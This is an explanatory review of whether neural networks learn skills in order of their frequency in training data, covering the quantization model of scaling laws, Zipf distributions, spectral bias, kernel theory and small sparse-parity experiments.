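# Do neural networks learn skills and features in order of frequency?

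## Why average loss favours what is common

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters bit by bit until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A language model, for instance, takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. By the end of training, it can do many things that nobody programmed in, from closing brackets to naming capital cities. One hypothesis is that networks learn these abilities in order of frequency, common ones first and rare ones later or never. If this is true, it may be possible to forecast a future capability by estimating how often it would help prediction in the training text, as Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*.

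The case for the hypothesis starts from the quantity that training lowers.

### Expected loss and gradient descent

A loss is a number for how wrong a single output was. For language models it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0 on that token; a model that gave it about 1 in 150 has a loss of 5. The expected loss is the average error over the training distribution, in which each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If a fraction p₁ of inputs is of one kind, with average loss ℓ₁, a fraction p₂ of another kind, and so on, then

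L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + …

Gradient descent is the standard way of lowering L. Each step calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls with each parameter (the gradient) and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, the gradient is estimated from a small random batch of examples, and the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD. Since L is a weighted sum, its gradient is a weighted sum with the same weights. A kind of input that makes up a millionth of the data therefore contributes, on average, a millionth of its own gradient to each step. Most batches contain no such input, so its contribution is usually zero and occasionally much larger than average.

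### What a skill is worth

A skill here is an ability that lowers the loss on some identifiable set of inputs. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. The representation is usually a direction in the network's hidden layer, which means a pattern of activity across the units between input and output. The use frequency of a skill or feature is the fraction of training inputs on which it helps. If a skill with use frequency p lowers the loss on those inputs from b to a, learning it lowers the expected loss by p(b − a), which is the skill's utility.

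A small improvement on common inputs can lower the average loss more than a large improvement on rare ones. A skill that lowers the loss by 5 nats on one input in a million reduces the average by 5 × 0.000001, or 0.000005 nats. On that one input, the probability of the right token rises from below 1 percent to near certainty, which anyone reading the output would notice. A skill that lowers the loss by 0.01 nats on every tenth input reduces the average by 0.001 nats, two hundred times as much, even though it multiplies the probability of the right token by only about 1.01, a change no reader would notice.

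To be worth as much as the common one, the rare skill would have to save 1,000 nats per use, which is far more than there normally is to save. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.8 nats. Utility is the saving per use multiplied by the frequency of use, but frequency gets most of the attention because it can vary by factors of millions, while the saving has a practical ceiling. The saving can also be arbitrarily small, so a very common skill that saves almost nothing can be worth less than a rarer one that saves a lot. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses "utility" in the same way for networks that learn a mixture of numerical tasks, where it means the frequency of a task multiplied by the weight of a feature in that task's loss.

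The formula p(b − a) treats each skill as if it worked alone. But several skills often help on the same input, and how much each one helps then depends on which others the network already has. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to small sums gains less on those sums from learning a general method of addition.

A network has limited capacity (parameters, neurons or dimensions), so utility can affect which skills and features it learns as well as how fast it learns them. Skills and features compete for this capacity, and when two of them need the same part of it, keeping the one with higher utility gives the lower expected loss. Features can also share dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition, so the competition is not strictly all-or-nothing.

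The expected loss determines how much learning a skill is worth, but how quickly a network learns it also depends on the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into parameter changes. In deep linear networks, which are simple enough for theorists to solve exactly, ordinary gradient descent from a small starting point learns the components of a task one by one, strongest first, and a component of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified form of the newer optimizer Muon, learns the weaker components first, and each takes a time proportional to the square root of s. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which credits the analysis to Vasudeva and colleagues, adds that the spectral method learns common and rare kinds of data faster and more evenly than gradient descent does. The order of learning therefore depends on both the loss and the optimizer,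 and changing the optimizer could make the learning times more equal.

### How unequal the frequencies are

This would matter little if all skills were about equally common, but in language, at least, the things that are easy to count vary widely in frequency. The Brown Corpus, a collection of slightly over a million words of American English, contains "the" 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Such frequencies are usually idealised as a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to a negative power of k. With a power of −1, the second word is half as common as the first and the thousandth is a thousandth as common. The fit is loose even at the top of the list, where this distribution predicts about 23,000 occurrences of "and".

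Suppose a vocabulary of 10,000 words followed this law exactly. The ten most common words would make up 30 percent of all text, and the 9,000 rarest would together make up 24 percent. Each of those 9,000 would account, on average, for about one word in 38,000. If skills are distributed similarly, a good part of the achievable reduction in loss comes from rare skills, each of which is hardly worth learning for a network of limited capacity.

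We don't know whether skills follow a Zipf distribution, because nobody has a list of them to count. Michaud and colleagues adopt it as an explicit hypothesis. Even for words, the law is approximate. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 English texts, and one version gave an acceptable fit to more than 40 percent of them over the whole range of frequencies. The argument from average loss needs only that frequencies be very unequal, so it doesn't require an exact Zipf distribution. Theories that derive exact numerical laws from the Zipf form depend more on its accuracy.

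### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that networks learn skills in order of frequency can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

*Order in time* is the claim that, within a single training run, more common skills have earlier emergence points. A skill's emergence point is the training step at which performance on it passes a set threshold. We would expect this order because more common skills get more weight in the gradient. A rare skill that reliably emerges before a more common one would be evidence against the claim if both reduce the loss by the same amount per use. A stronger test would be to raise the frequency of one skill, changing nothing else, and see whether it emerges sooner. If it doesn't, frequency was not setting the order. One common skill that emerges late is weaker evidence, because it may simply be hard to learn.

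*Order across model sizes* concerns networks of different sizes trained on the same distribution until none of them improves any further. The claim is that the small ones end up with the common skills and each larger one adds rarer skills, because skills compete for capacity and training speed no longer matters. A fully trained small network that had the rare skills but lacked common ones of equal saving would be a counterexample. The claim would also fail if the small network acquired the missing skills with longer training, because size would then have affected only speed, and the result would be an order in time. Huang and colleagues formalise this distinction by comparing a large model on a realistic budget with a small one on unlimited data. If the small model would eventually reach the large one's loss, they call the difference "learnable via data scaling". If a gap would remain even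 with unlimited data, they call it "learnable via model scaling", and only then is size itself responsible. Comparing released language models at the end of their ordinary training cannot separate these cases.

*Order across dataset sizes* is the order in which skills appear as the training set grows. The network has more capacity than it needs and is trained on each set until performance on fresh examples stops improving. A rare skill may be missing because the set holds too few examples of it. If one input in a million uses the skill, a set of 100,000 examples will contain no instance of it about nine times out of ten, while a set of ten million will contain about ten. The claim that this order follows frequency would fail if skills emerged at the same dataset size whatever their frequency, or if the number of examples needed varied so much between skills that frequency didn't predict the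 order. Repeating examples helps to tell a shortage of data from a shortage of training, because going over the same ten examples a thousand times supplies plenty of gradient but no new information.

The quantization model treats skills as indivisible units that a network has either learned or not, and it includes a separate argument for each of these orders. Michaud and colleagues also note that when a network sees every example only once, as is usual in the main training phase of large language models, a larger dataset means a longer training run. Order in time and order across dataset sizes are then the same, so they cannot be distinguished by observation alone.

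In other settings, the skill a network learns first can differ from the one it would do best to keep. If one skill is common but hard and another is rare but easy, a large network might well learn the easy one first. A small network trained to convergence with room for only one would still do better to keep the common one.

### Fourier frequency and simple functions

Research on how networks learn also uses "frequency" in the Fourier sense, which is unrelated to how often an input occurs. Fourier analysis breaks a function into waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the range of inputs, and high-frequency waves vary quickly. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit the low-frequency waves first.

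Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5, from 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Every training step used all 200 points, so no input was more common than another, but the network still fitted the slow waves first. In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so the fastest wave contributed about a hundred times as much to the loss as the slowest. The network still learned the slow waves first. Spectral bias, this tendency to learn slow waves first, can therefore work against utility as well as use frequency.

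A broader idea is simplicity bias, a preference for simple functions over complicated ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) describes this bias as arising during training, when the network first learns an essentially linear classifier and later adds complexity. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) attributes it to how parameter settings correspond to functions, which is a bias present before any data are used. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that several notions of simplicity are in current use, including spectral bias, and that they are not identical.

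In natural data, simplicity and frequency are hard to separate. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review work in which the predictions of language models first track the frequencies of single words, then those of word pairs, then those of triples. These patterns become more complex, but they also become rarer, because no three-word sequence can occur more often than either two-word sequence inside it. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that models may be biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns happen to be common in nature or because of how people collect data. This could explain some of the word-sequence result, but it is hard to see how it would explain the sine waves, since each one runs through all 200 points.

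*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that includes both simplicity and frequency. It treats an idealised learner as a compressor that chooses the hypothesis with the smallest sum of the model's description length and N times its average excess loss, where N is the number of training examples. Simplicity affects the description length, and frequency affects the average loss. A skill is worth adding once N exceeds its description length divided by the amount it reduces the average loss. If each of the two skills in the arithmetic above took 10,000 nats to describe, the common one would be worth adding at 10 million examples and the rare one at 2 billion. If the rare skill's description were two hundred times shorter, it would also be worth adding at 10 million. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits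 that carried several clues of different complexity, and found that networks switched between clues as the dataset grew, in the same way as the ideal compressor. These results concern order across dataset sizes, so they leave open the order in which a network learns skills during training.

### The question in the theory of regulators

Weighting by frequency also affects how far the theory of regulators applies to trained networks. A regulator is a system, such as a thermostat, that holds an outcome steady against disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, begin by defining a good regulator as one that secures a good outcome for all values of the disturbance. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, shows that under suitable technical conditions, a system that adapts to every signal in a class must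 contain a part that can generate them all. By that standard a rare disturbance counts as much as a common one. Training weights each disturbance by how often it occurs, so a network can reach a low expected loss while handling some disturbances badly, and it is then unclear how much such theorems imply about it. Conant and Ashby's proof does use the relative frequencies of events, but it requires the outcome to be exactly as predictable as possible under those frequencies, so even a very rare event matters. Their conclusion is also weaker than their title. As *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out, the regulator's action need only be a fixed function of the system's state, and in some set-ups a constant action qualifies. More recent results do not require perfection. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume only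 that an agent's failure rate is limited for every goal in a large set, and they find that an imperfect agent need not learn the improbable transitions of its environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead uses an average over a distribution of tests, which is closer to how training works, and derives internal structure only for the distinctions that those tests probe.

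## Theory: scaling as the learning of ever rarer skills

A neural network's loss falls as the network grows or trains on more data. Some loss always remains, because nothing can predict text perfectly. The rest, called the excess loss, is roughly proportional to a negative power of the number of parameters, and to another negative power of the number of training examples. These scaling laws hold over several orders of magnitude, and their exponents are often around 0.1, according to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024). With an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold increase in parameters or data removes only about a fifth of the excess loss.

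Single abilities, by contrast, can be absent over a long range of network sizes and then appear within a short one. Michaud and colleagues devised the quantization model to explain both this pattern and the smooth curve. In their account, the curve is the sum of many small jumps, each of which occurs when the network acquires a skill, and common skills come first. Some of their derivations produce this order, while others assume it.

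### The three hypotheses

One hypothesis is that many prediction problems break down into a set of indivisible skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that the loss depends only on which quanta the network has learned. A second is that some quanta lower the loss more than others, so an optimally trained network should learn those that lower it most first, and a larger network or dataset should let it learn more of them. A third is that how often each quantum is used follows a power law.

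The natural order ranks quanta by usefulness. It becomes an order of frequency once Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount each time it helps. They also assume that each input relies on at most one quantum, so that they can add up the reductions without accounting for how quanta interact.

### From frequencies to a loss curve

Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. The k-th has a use frequency of

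pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the sum 1 + 2^(−(α+1)) + 3^(−(α+1)) + …, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. As before, a and b are the average losses on an input with and without the quantum it needs. A network with the first n quanta then has an expected loss of

Lₙ = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The excess over a is the saving per use, multiplied by the total frequency of everything the network has yet to learn. For large n, replacing the sum with an integral gives

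Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

so the excess loss is proportional to n^(−α). The exponent is α, one less than the exponent of the frequencies, because there are more quanta at higher ranks. Between ranks n and 2n there are n quanta, each with a frequency of the order of n^(−(α+1)), and together they account for about n^(−α). Each further doubling of the rank adds a fixed fraction of the amount before it, which leaves the power unchanged.

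The curve can keep nearly the same shape even if quanta don't all save the same amount. Michaud and colleagues also consider a case where a network without the relevant quantum guesses a token at its base rate, so its loss is −ln pₖ, and a network with the quantum has a loss of zero. Rarer quanta then save more per use. The excess loss gains an extra term proportional to n^(−α) ln n, which makes little difference to the exponent when n is large. The learning order also hardly changes, because the saving per use grows much more slowly than frequency falls. If α is 0.5, the 10,000th quantum saves about 14.8 nats per use and the 100th about 7.9, but the 100th is used a thousand times as often.

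### Parameters, examples and training steps

Researchers don't set n directly, so to derive a scaling law from this formula, Michaud and colleagues need to know how many quanta a network can learn with a given amount of each resource.

They assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and its excess loss is proportional to N^(−α).

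The derivation for data assumes that a large network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of D examples and learns a quantum if at least τ of them use it. The set contains about Dpₖ examples of the k-th quantum, so the last quantum learned, the n-th, satisfies Dpₙ = τ. The number of quanta learned, n, is therefore proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), which makes the excess loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

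If the network sees every example only once, training time may limit how much it learns. Michaud and colleagues tentatively assume that the number of steps needed to learn quantum k is proportional to 1/pₖ, reasoning that if the gradients for learning the quanta follow a power law, the learning times may too. If the most common quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes Tn^(α+1) steps, so in S steps the network learns about (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta. The loss exponent is again α/(α+1).

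To see what these formulas imply, take α = 0.5, for which ζ(1.5) is about 2.612, and let τ be 100.

| Quanta learned | Share of uses still unmet | Frequency of the last quantum | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 3.8 in 10,000 | 260,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.2 in 100,000 | 8.3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 3.8 in 10 million | 260 million |

Going from 100 quanta to 10,000 cuts the unmet share to a tenth, but it takes 100 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as many examples. The data requirement grows faster because random sampling keeps supplying examples of quanta the network has already learned. A dataset with 100 examples of the 10,000th most common quantum also contains about 100 million examples of the most common one.

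Language seems to have a much longer tail than this. For Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083. If that is the value of α, a model that has learned the first 100 quanta still lacks those needed for about 65 percent of uses, and one that has learned the first 10,000 lacks those needed for 44 percent. Halving the excess loss would take roughly 4,200 times as many quanta.

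### Where the order is a premise

In the derivation for parameters, a network of limited capacity minimizes its expected loss by keeping the most common quanta. This follows mathematically if all quanta take up the same capacity, reduce the loss equally whenever they are used, and work independently. It doesn't follow that gradient descent will find this selection, but Michaud and colleagues assume that it does when they refer to optimally trained networks.

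The assumption that every quantum takes the same number of parameters is also doubtful, since a person's date of birth probably takes fewer than a method of long division. If parameter counts and reductions in loss vary, the best order is by utility per parameter. In the example with α = 0.5, a quantum that needs a tenth as many parameters as its neighbours should be learned as early as one that is ten times as common, so it would move from rank 10,000 to about rank 2,150. Individual quanta could therefore be learned far out of frequency order. But if the variations are limited in size and unrelated to frequency, the excess loss still falls as N^(−α), so the curve doesn't show that the order has changed.

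As dataset size increases, models learn quanta in order of frequency because rarer quanta need more data to appear τ times. This assumes that τ is the same for every quantum, because a quantum that needs ten times as many examples is learned as late as one that is ten times rarer.

The theory is least informative about training steps. It assumes that the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/pₖ, which already implies that more frequent skills are learned first. The model therefore can't be used as evidence for that order, only to derive its consequences for the loss.

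### One example or a hundred

An earlier model by Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, sets the threshold at a single example. The learner is a lookup table. It stores every item it sees together with the item's label, recalls the label if the item comes up again, and makes an error if the item is new. If item i has a frequency of θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

θ₁(1 − θ₁)^n + θ₂(1 − θ₂)^n + θ₃(1 − θ₃)^n + …

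Each term is the chance that the next item is i, multiplied by the chance that i has not occurred before. Items with frequencies much higher than 1/n have almost certainly occurred, and those with frequencies much lower have little chance of being next, so most of the error comes from items with frequencies near 1/n. With Zipf frequencies, the error falls as n^(−α/(α+1)), which is the exponent the quantization model gives for data. The threshold changes how many examples a network needs but not the exponent.

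Hutter tried this on real word frequencies, using the first 20,469 words of a book from a standard text collection. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first. With more data, the error fell faster than the power law implied, because the sample contained a finite number of different words and the learner eventually ran out of new ones.

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, identifies this process with the Santa Fe process, an older model from linguistics. In this toy model of text, each token consists of a position in a fixed random sequence of bits and the bit stored there. A long text reveals the frequently mentioned bits early and the others slowly. The number of different positions mentioned grows as the text length to the power 1/(α+1). Linguists call this kind of vocabulary growth Heaps' law, and the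 exponent is the same as for the growth in quanta with dataset size.

The threshold doesn't change the exponent, but it does affect how closely the order of learning follows frequency. Suppose one quantum is twice as common as another and training examples arrive at random. If each takes one example to learn, the rarer one is learned first a third of the time. This falls to about 6 percent if each takes ten examples, and to less than one in a million if each takes a hundred.

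The reason is that random variation averages out over repeated draws. Seeing τ uses of a quantum takes τ/p examples on average, with a standard deviation of about √τ/p, so the relative spread is about 1/√τ. The spread is therefore about as large as the average when the threshold τ is 1, but only about 10 percent of it when τ is 100. Even then, the order is only approximate. The 10,000th and 10,100th quanta in the worked example differ in frequency by about 1.5 percent, so either is almost equally likely to come first. A test of the frequency order should therefore compare skills whose frequencies differ substantially.

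The learning curves are also noisier when one example suffices. In Hutter's model, each prediction is either right or wrong, so as errors become rare, it takes more repeated runs to measure the error at a given dataset size. If the errors are averaged over the course of a run, a single run is enough to show the power law. Michaud and colleagues note that a threshold well above 1 also reduces the variation.

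### Kernel regression

Theorists can derive an order of learning in kernel regression, which is simpler than a neural network. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples, and the kernel is the function that measures this similarity. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain conditions.

For a given kernel and distribution of inputs, any target function is a sum of basic patterns called eigenmodes. Each has an eigenvalue, a number that depends on how strongly the kernel connects the inputs that share the pattern. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) splits the expected error into one part per eigenmode and shows that the parts for modes with larger eigenvalues shrink first as the number of examples grows. *The Eigenlearning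 Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2023) describes this as competition between modes. It gives each mode a learnability of λ/(λ + κ), where λ is its eigenvalue and κ falls as the dataset grows. The learnabilities sum to at most the number of training examples, so one mode can gain only if others lose.

The order in time is similar. Under gradient descent on the full distribution, the error in a mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), so learning it takes a time proportional to 1/λ. This matches the quantization model's rule for training steps if the eigenvalue equals the skill's use frequency. The two are equal for a kernel that gives two inputs a similarity of 1 if they need the same skill and 0 otherwise. This kernel has one eigenmode for each skill, and its eigenvalue is the fraction p of inputs that need that skill. In this special case, learning time is therefore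 proportional to 1/p.

The special case excludes any transfer between skills. With other kernels, eigenvalues also reflect how the kernel relates different inputs, and their order may not depend on frequency at all. When inputs are evenly spread, common kernels give slow waves larger eigenvalues than fast ones, which produces the spectral bias that Rahaman and colleagues found in networks. The eigenvalues don't depend on the target function, so a mode with a small eigenvalue is learned late even if learning it would greatly lower the loss.

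Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) argue in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* that kernel approximations are too weak to explain the success of today's language and vision models. Those models learn new internal features during training, whereas a kernel's measure of similarity stays fixed.

### Where the power law might come from

Brill derives the power law in use frequencies from a more basic model in which all possible inputs are points on a high-dimensional grid. A link joins two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right output at both. Linked points form clusters, and Brill equates each cluster's function with a quantum. A general-purpose network receives its inputs in a form unrelated to this structure, so Brill treats the links as random.

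Percolation theory, the mathematics of random clusters, then gives the frequencies. At a critical density of links, the cluster sizes follow a power law. If the grid has six or more dimensions, the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(−2). Each cluster's share of the inputs and contribution to the loss are proportional to its size, so the quanta have a Zipf distribution with α = 1.

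Brill also drops the assumption that every quantum is all-or-nothing and takes the same capacity. The more capacity a network gives a cluster, the more exactly it can approximate that cluster's function. Loss is lowest when capacity goes first to the largest cluster, then also to the next as returns on the first diminish. For a standard type of network at the critical density, the k-th cluster gets a share of capacity proportional to 1/k, up to a rank beyond which clusters get nothing. A network of a given size would then handle common skills accurately, rarer ones crudely and the rarest not at all. Skills would still emerge in order of frequency, but each would emerge more gradually. Like the original model, this version assumes that training reaches the best allocation.

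Above the critical density, one giant cluster dominates the data, and the network's task is to approximate a single function more and more finely, so there are no separate skills to order by frequency. The loss still falls as a power law, but its exponent now depends on the dimension of the cluster.

The predicted exponents are hard to match to real networks. An exponent of 1 for model size is about ten times the value that Brill cites as typical, although the prediction is for effective degrees of freedom, and how these relate to parameters is an open question. Dataset size needs no such conversion, and α = 1 gives an exponent of 1/2, which is still several times too high. A single giant cluster with many dimensions would more easily produce a data exponent near 0.1, but then frequency order would not explain the exponent.

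### When size and data both limit learning

The original model treats parameters and data as separate limits, so whichever is scarcer determines how many quanta the network learns. In practice, larger networks also learn more from the same data, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. Two papers from 2026 develop the theory for cases where several limits apply at once.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a network by its frontier, the rank that separates learned patterns from unlearned ones. With α defined as above, the excess loss is proportional to the frontier's rank to the power −α. The scaling law for any resource then follows from how quickly that resource moves the frontier. If several resources are limited, the excess loss is approximately the largest of the losses that each limit would cause alone. The paper also proves that the data exponent does not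 depend on the threshold number of examples.

They explicitly assume the frequency order, which they call "greedy learning bias": a network learns each pattern at least as well as any rarer one. Because the order is assumed, it gains no support from the framework's success in reproducing familiar scaling laws. They relax a different assumption by making the number of patterns a network can hold proportional to N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and measures how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters. The parameter exponent then becomes γα, so α can no longer be inferred from it without knowing γ.

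Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a combined formula on language models that trained repeatedly on a small amount of text. In the widely used Chinchilla law, one term depends on model size and another on data, and the two simply add up. It follows that extra text should lower the loss by the same amount for every model. Xu and colleagues found that larger models gained more. The formula based on quanta allows for this:

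L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Here U is the number of different tokens in the training text, E is the loss that no model can remove, and A and B are fitted constants. With unlimited data, the formula reduces to the parameter law of the quantization model, and with unlimited parameters, it reduces to that model's data law. Xu and colleagues also proposed a version called SoftQ, which adds a constant that controls how sharply the formula passes from one limit to the other.

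They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the training settings for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset size. The typical error in the fitted loss was 0.027 for the Chinchilla law, 0.013 for the quanta formula and 0.008 for SoftQ. When they fitted the laws without the largest dataset and used them to predict its results, the errors were 0.031, 0.015 and 0.006, respectively. The quanta formula was more accurate than the Chinchilla law in both tests, even though it has one fewer constant to adjust.

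This is good evidence that model size and data interact roughly as the theory suggests, at least for small models. It is much weaker evidence about the order of learning, because the experiment measured only total loss. Any theory in which two resources limit the same quantity could give a similar formula. In the SoftQ fit, the data exponent for an infinitely large model is 0.125, which corresponds to an α of about 0.14. Halving the excess loss of such a model would take 256 times as much distinct text.

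### Power laws without a frequency order

A loss curve combines the results for all skills, so it can't show which ones a network has learned, but its exponents could still count against the quantization model. If the parameter exponent is α, the model predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is slightly smaller. The evidence is mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and found that the data exponent was smaller in most of one large group, as predicted, but they judged the results too messy to support or contradict the model. Dębowski notes that in the well-known 2020 measurements by Kaplan and colleagues, the data exponent (0.095) was larger than the parameter exponent (0.076), while later experiments agree with the prediction.

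The model's extensions make it harder to refute on this point. With the efficiency factor from *Effective Frontiers*, an α of 0.105 and a γ of 0.72 would reproduce both of Kaplan's numbers. But γ is then chosen to fit, and matching two measurements with two constants is only weak evidence that the theory is right.

Another check is to estimate α from text, without training a network. Dębowski uses measurements, made with a compression algorithm, of how the information content of text grows with its length. These measurements imply an α of about 0.25, which gives exponents of 0.25 for parameters and 0.2 for data, roughly two to three times Kaplan's values. The mismatch may not refute the theory, because the texts in the two sets of measurements differed greatly in size.

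Power-law curves also arise when the quantization model's assumptions are false. Hutter shows that the lookup table's error still falls as 1/n when item frequencies fall exponentially rather than following a Zipf distribution. That exponent is much larger than those of real networks, so this case is easy to distinguish from the Zipf case. A smooth process with no discrete skills is harder to rule out. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and concede that a smooth account of scaling might be simpler.

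Cagnetta and colleagues describe a case in which units vary in frequency but their frequencies don't determine the exponent. They generate artificial sequences with a grammar that expands a label into symbols over several levels, and they give the rules at one level Zipf frequencies. Frequency does matter when the task is to identify the label, as the quantization model would suggest. A network can learn a rule once the rule's correlation with the label can be distinguished from random variation, and the number of examples this takes is inversely proportional to the rule's frequency. After an initial phase whose length depends on the grammar, the error falls with an exponent of α/(α+1). Experiments with deep convolutional networks closely matched these predictions.

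For next-token prediction, the exponent instead depends on the grammar's structure, such as the number of rules for each symbol. The network learns in stages to use context from further back, and the loss follows a power law even if all rules are equally common. Giving the rules Zipf frequencies changes the details of the curve but not its overall slope. Since language models train on next-token prediction, Cagnetta and colleagues consider the hierarchical structure of language a prime candidate for explaining these models' scaling laws.

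## Small networks trained on tasks of known frequency

Nobody can list the skills that language requires, but in an artificial task, researchers can define the skills, choose how often each appears and measure the loss on each separately. The most direct evidence about frequency comes from two such tasks: a collection of small puzzles about bits and a mixture of regression problems.

### Multitask sparse parity

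The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity problem, the answer is the parity of only a few of the bits, and the network has to learn which ones from examples. Michaud and colleagues combined many such problems into a dataset called multitask sparse parity. Each input starts with control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and the position of that 1 identifies the subtask. The task bits that follow are random, and the answer for each subtask is the parity of its own fixed subset of them.

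Take a miniature version with three subtasks and eight task bits, in which subtask 2 uses task bits 1, 4 and 7. The input

010 10110010

belongs to subtask 2, because the second control bit is 1. Task bits 1, 4 and 7 are all 1, which makes three ones, so the correct answer is 1. With the control bits 001, the same task bits would belong to subtask 3. If that subtask used task bits 3, 4 and 6, which are 1, 1 and 0, the answer would be 0.

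Any two of the three relevant bits carry no information about their parity, so a network that lacks the third can do no better than guess, for a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) per input. A network that uses all three can reduce the loss to zero. Learning any subtask therefore reduces the loss by the same amount on each input that needs it, and every input needs exactly one subtask. The relevant bits are chosen at random, so no subtask should be much harder than another. Under these conditions, the quantization model's order of usefulness is the same as the order of frequency.

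Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, each the parity of three bits drawn from 100 task bits. The frequency of the i-th subtask was proportional to i^(−1.4), which corresponds to α = 0.4. Their networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units and trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 20,000 fresh examples. An average batch contained about 6,900 examples of the most common subtask (35 percent) and just over one of the rarest.

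On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped steeply. The drop came after about 1,000 steps for the most common subtask and near 100,000 for rare ones, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. The network learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, but the learning times were less spread out than the theory assumes. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its loss was below 0.1 bits, and found that learning time was proportional to p^(−0.81), where p is the subtask's frequency, rather than p^(−1). A subtask a hundred times rarer therefore took about 42 times as long to learn.

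This is one reason why the average loss fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. It can't be the only reason, because learning times proportional to p^(−0.81) would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because the theory assumes infinitely many, ever rarer skills, whereas here the loss reaches zero once the network has learned all 500.

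To test the effect of dataset size D, Michaud and colleagues repeatedly trained a sufficiently wide network on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. Larger sets let it learn more subtasks, again roughly in order of frequency, and the number learned grew approximately as D^(1/(α+1)), as the theory predicts. The loss fit the theory's prediction less well when α was small. They think this is because they recorded each network when its average test loss was lowest, before it had learned some of the subtasks it would eventually learn.

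The order was noisiest across widths. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting values influence which subtasks it learns. All the runs for dataset size used the same random seed and width, which may partly explain their tidier order. The parameter exponent also differed slightly from α, falling below it when α was small and above it when α was large. The width experiment doesn't cleanly test the order across model sizes, because every network trained for the same number of steps. If rare subtasks take around 100,000 steps even with ample capacity, a narrow network that hasn't learned one after 200,000 steps may have needed more time rather than more capacity.

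Even so, this is good evidence that frequency causes the order. Apart from their frequencies, the subtasks are interchangeable, so it is hard to see what else could have made the common ones come first. The experiment also shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth power law. But the designers chose power-law frequencies and made the subtasks separate, with control bits that identify the right one on every input. Learning one parity doesn't help with another, whereas a language model that learns to add two-digit numbers has probably learned part of what it needs for three-digit numbers. (Compositional sparse parity, a later variant, has subtasks that build on others.) So we can't infer from this result whether the skills in natural text are separate enough for frequency to dominate in the same way.

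### A solvable model of the learning times

The quantization model simply assumes that learning time is proportional to 1/p. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive this rule from gradient descent, for a model with the skills already built in. Its output is

f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + a₃b₃g₃ + …

where gₖ is a fixed function that gives the right answer, as +1 or −1, on inputs from subtask k and gives 0 on all others. The target is the right answer multiplied by a constant S. Training only has to raise each product aₖbₖ, the strength Rₖ of the skill, from near zero to S.

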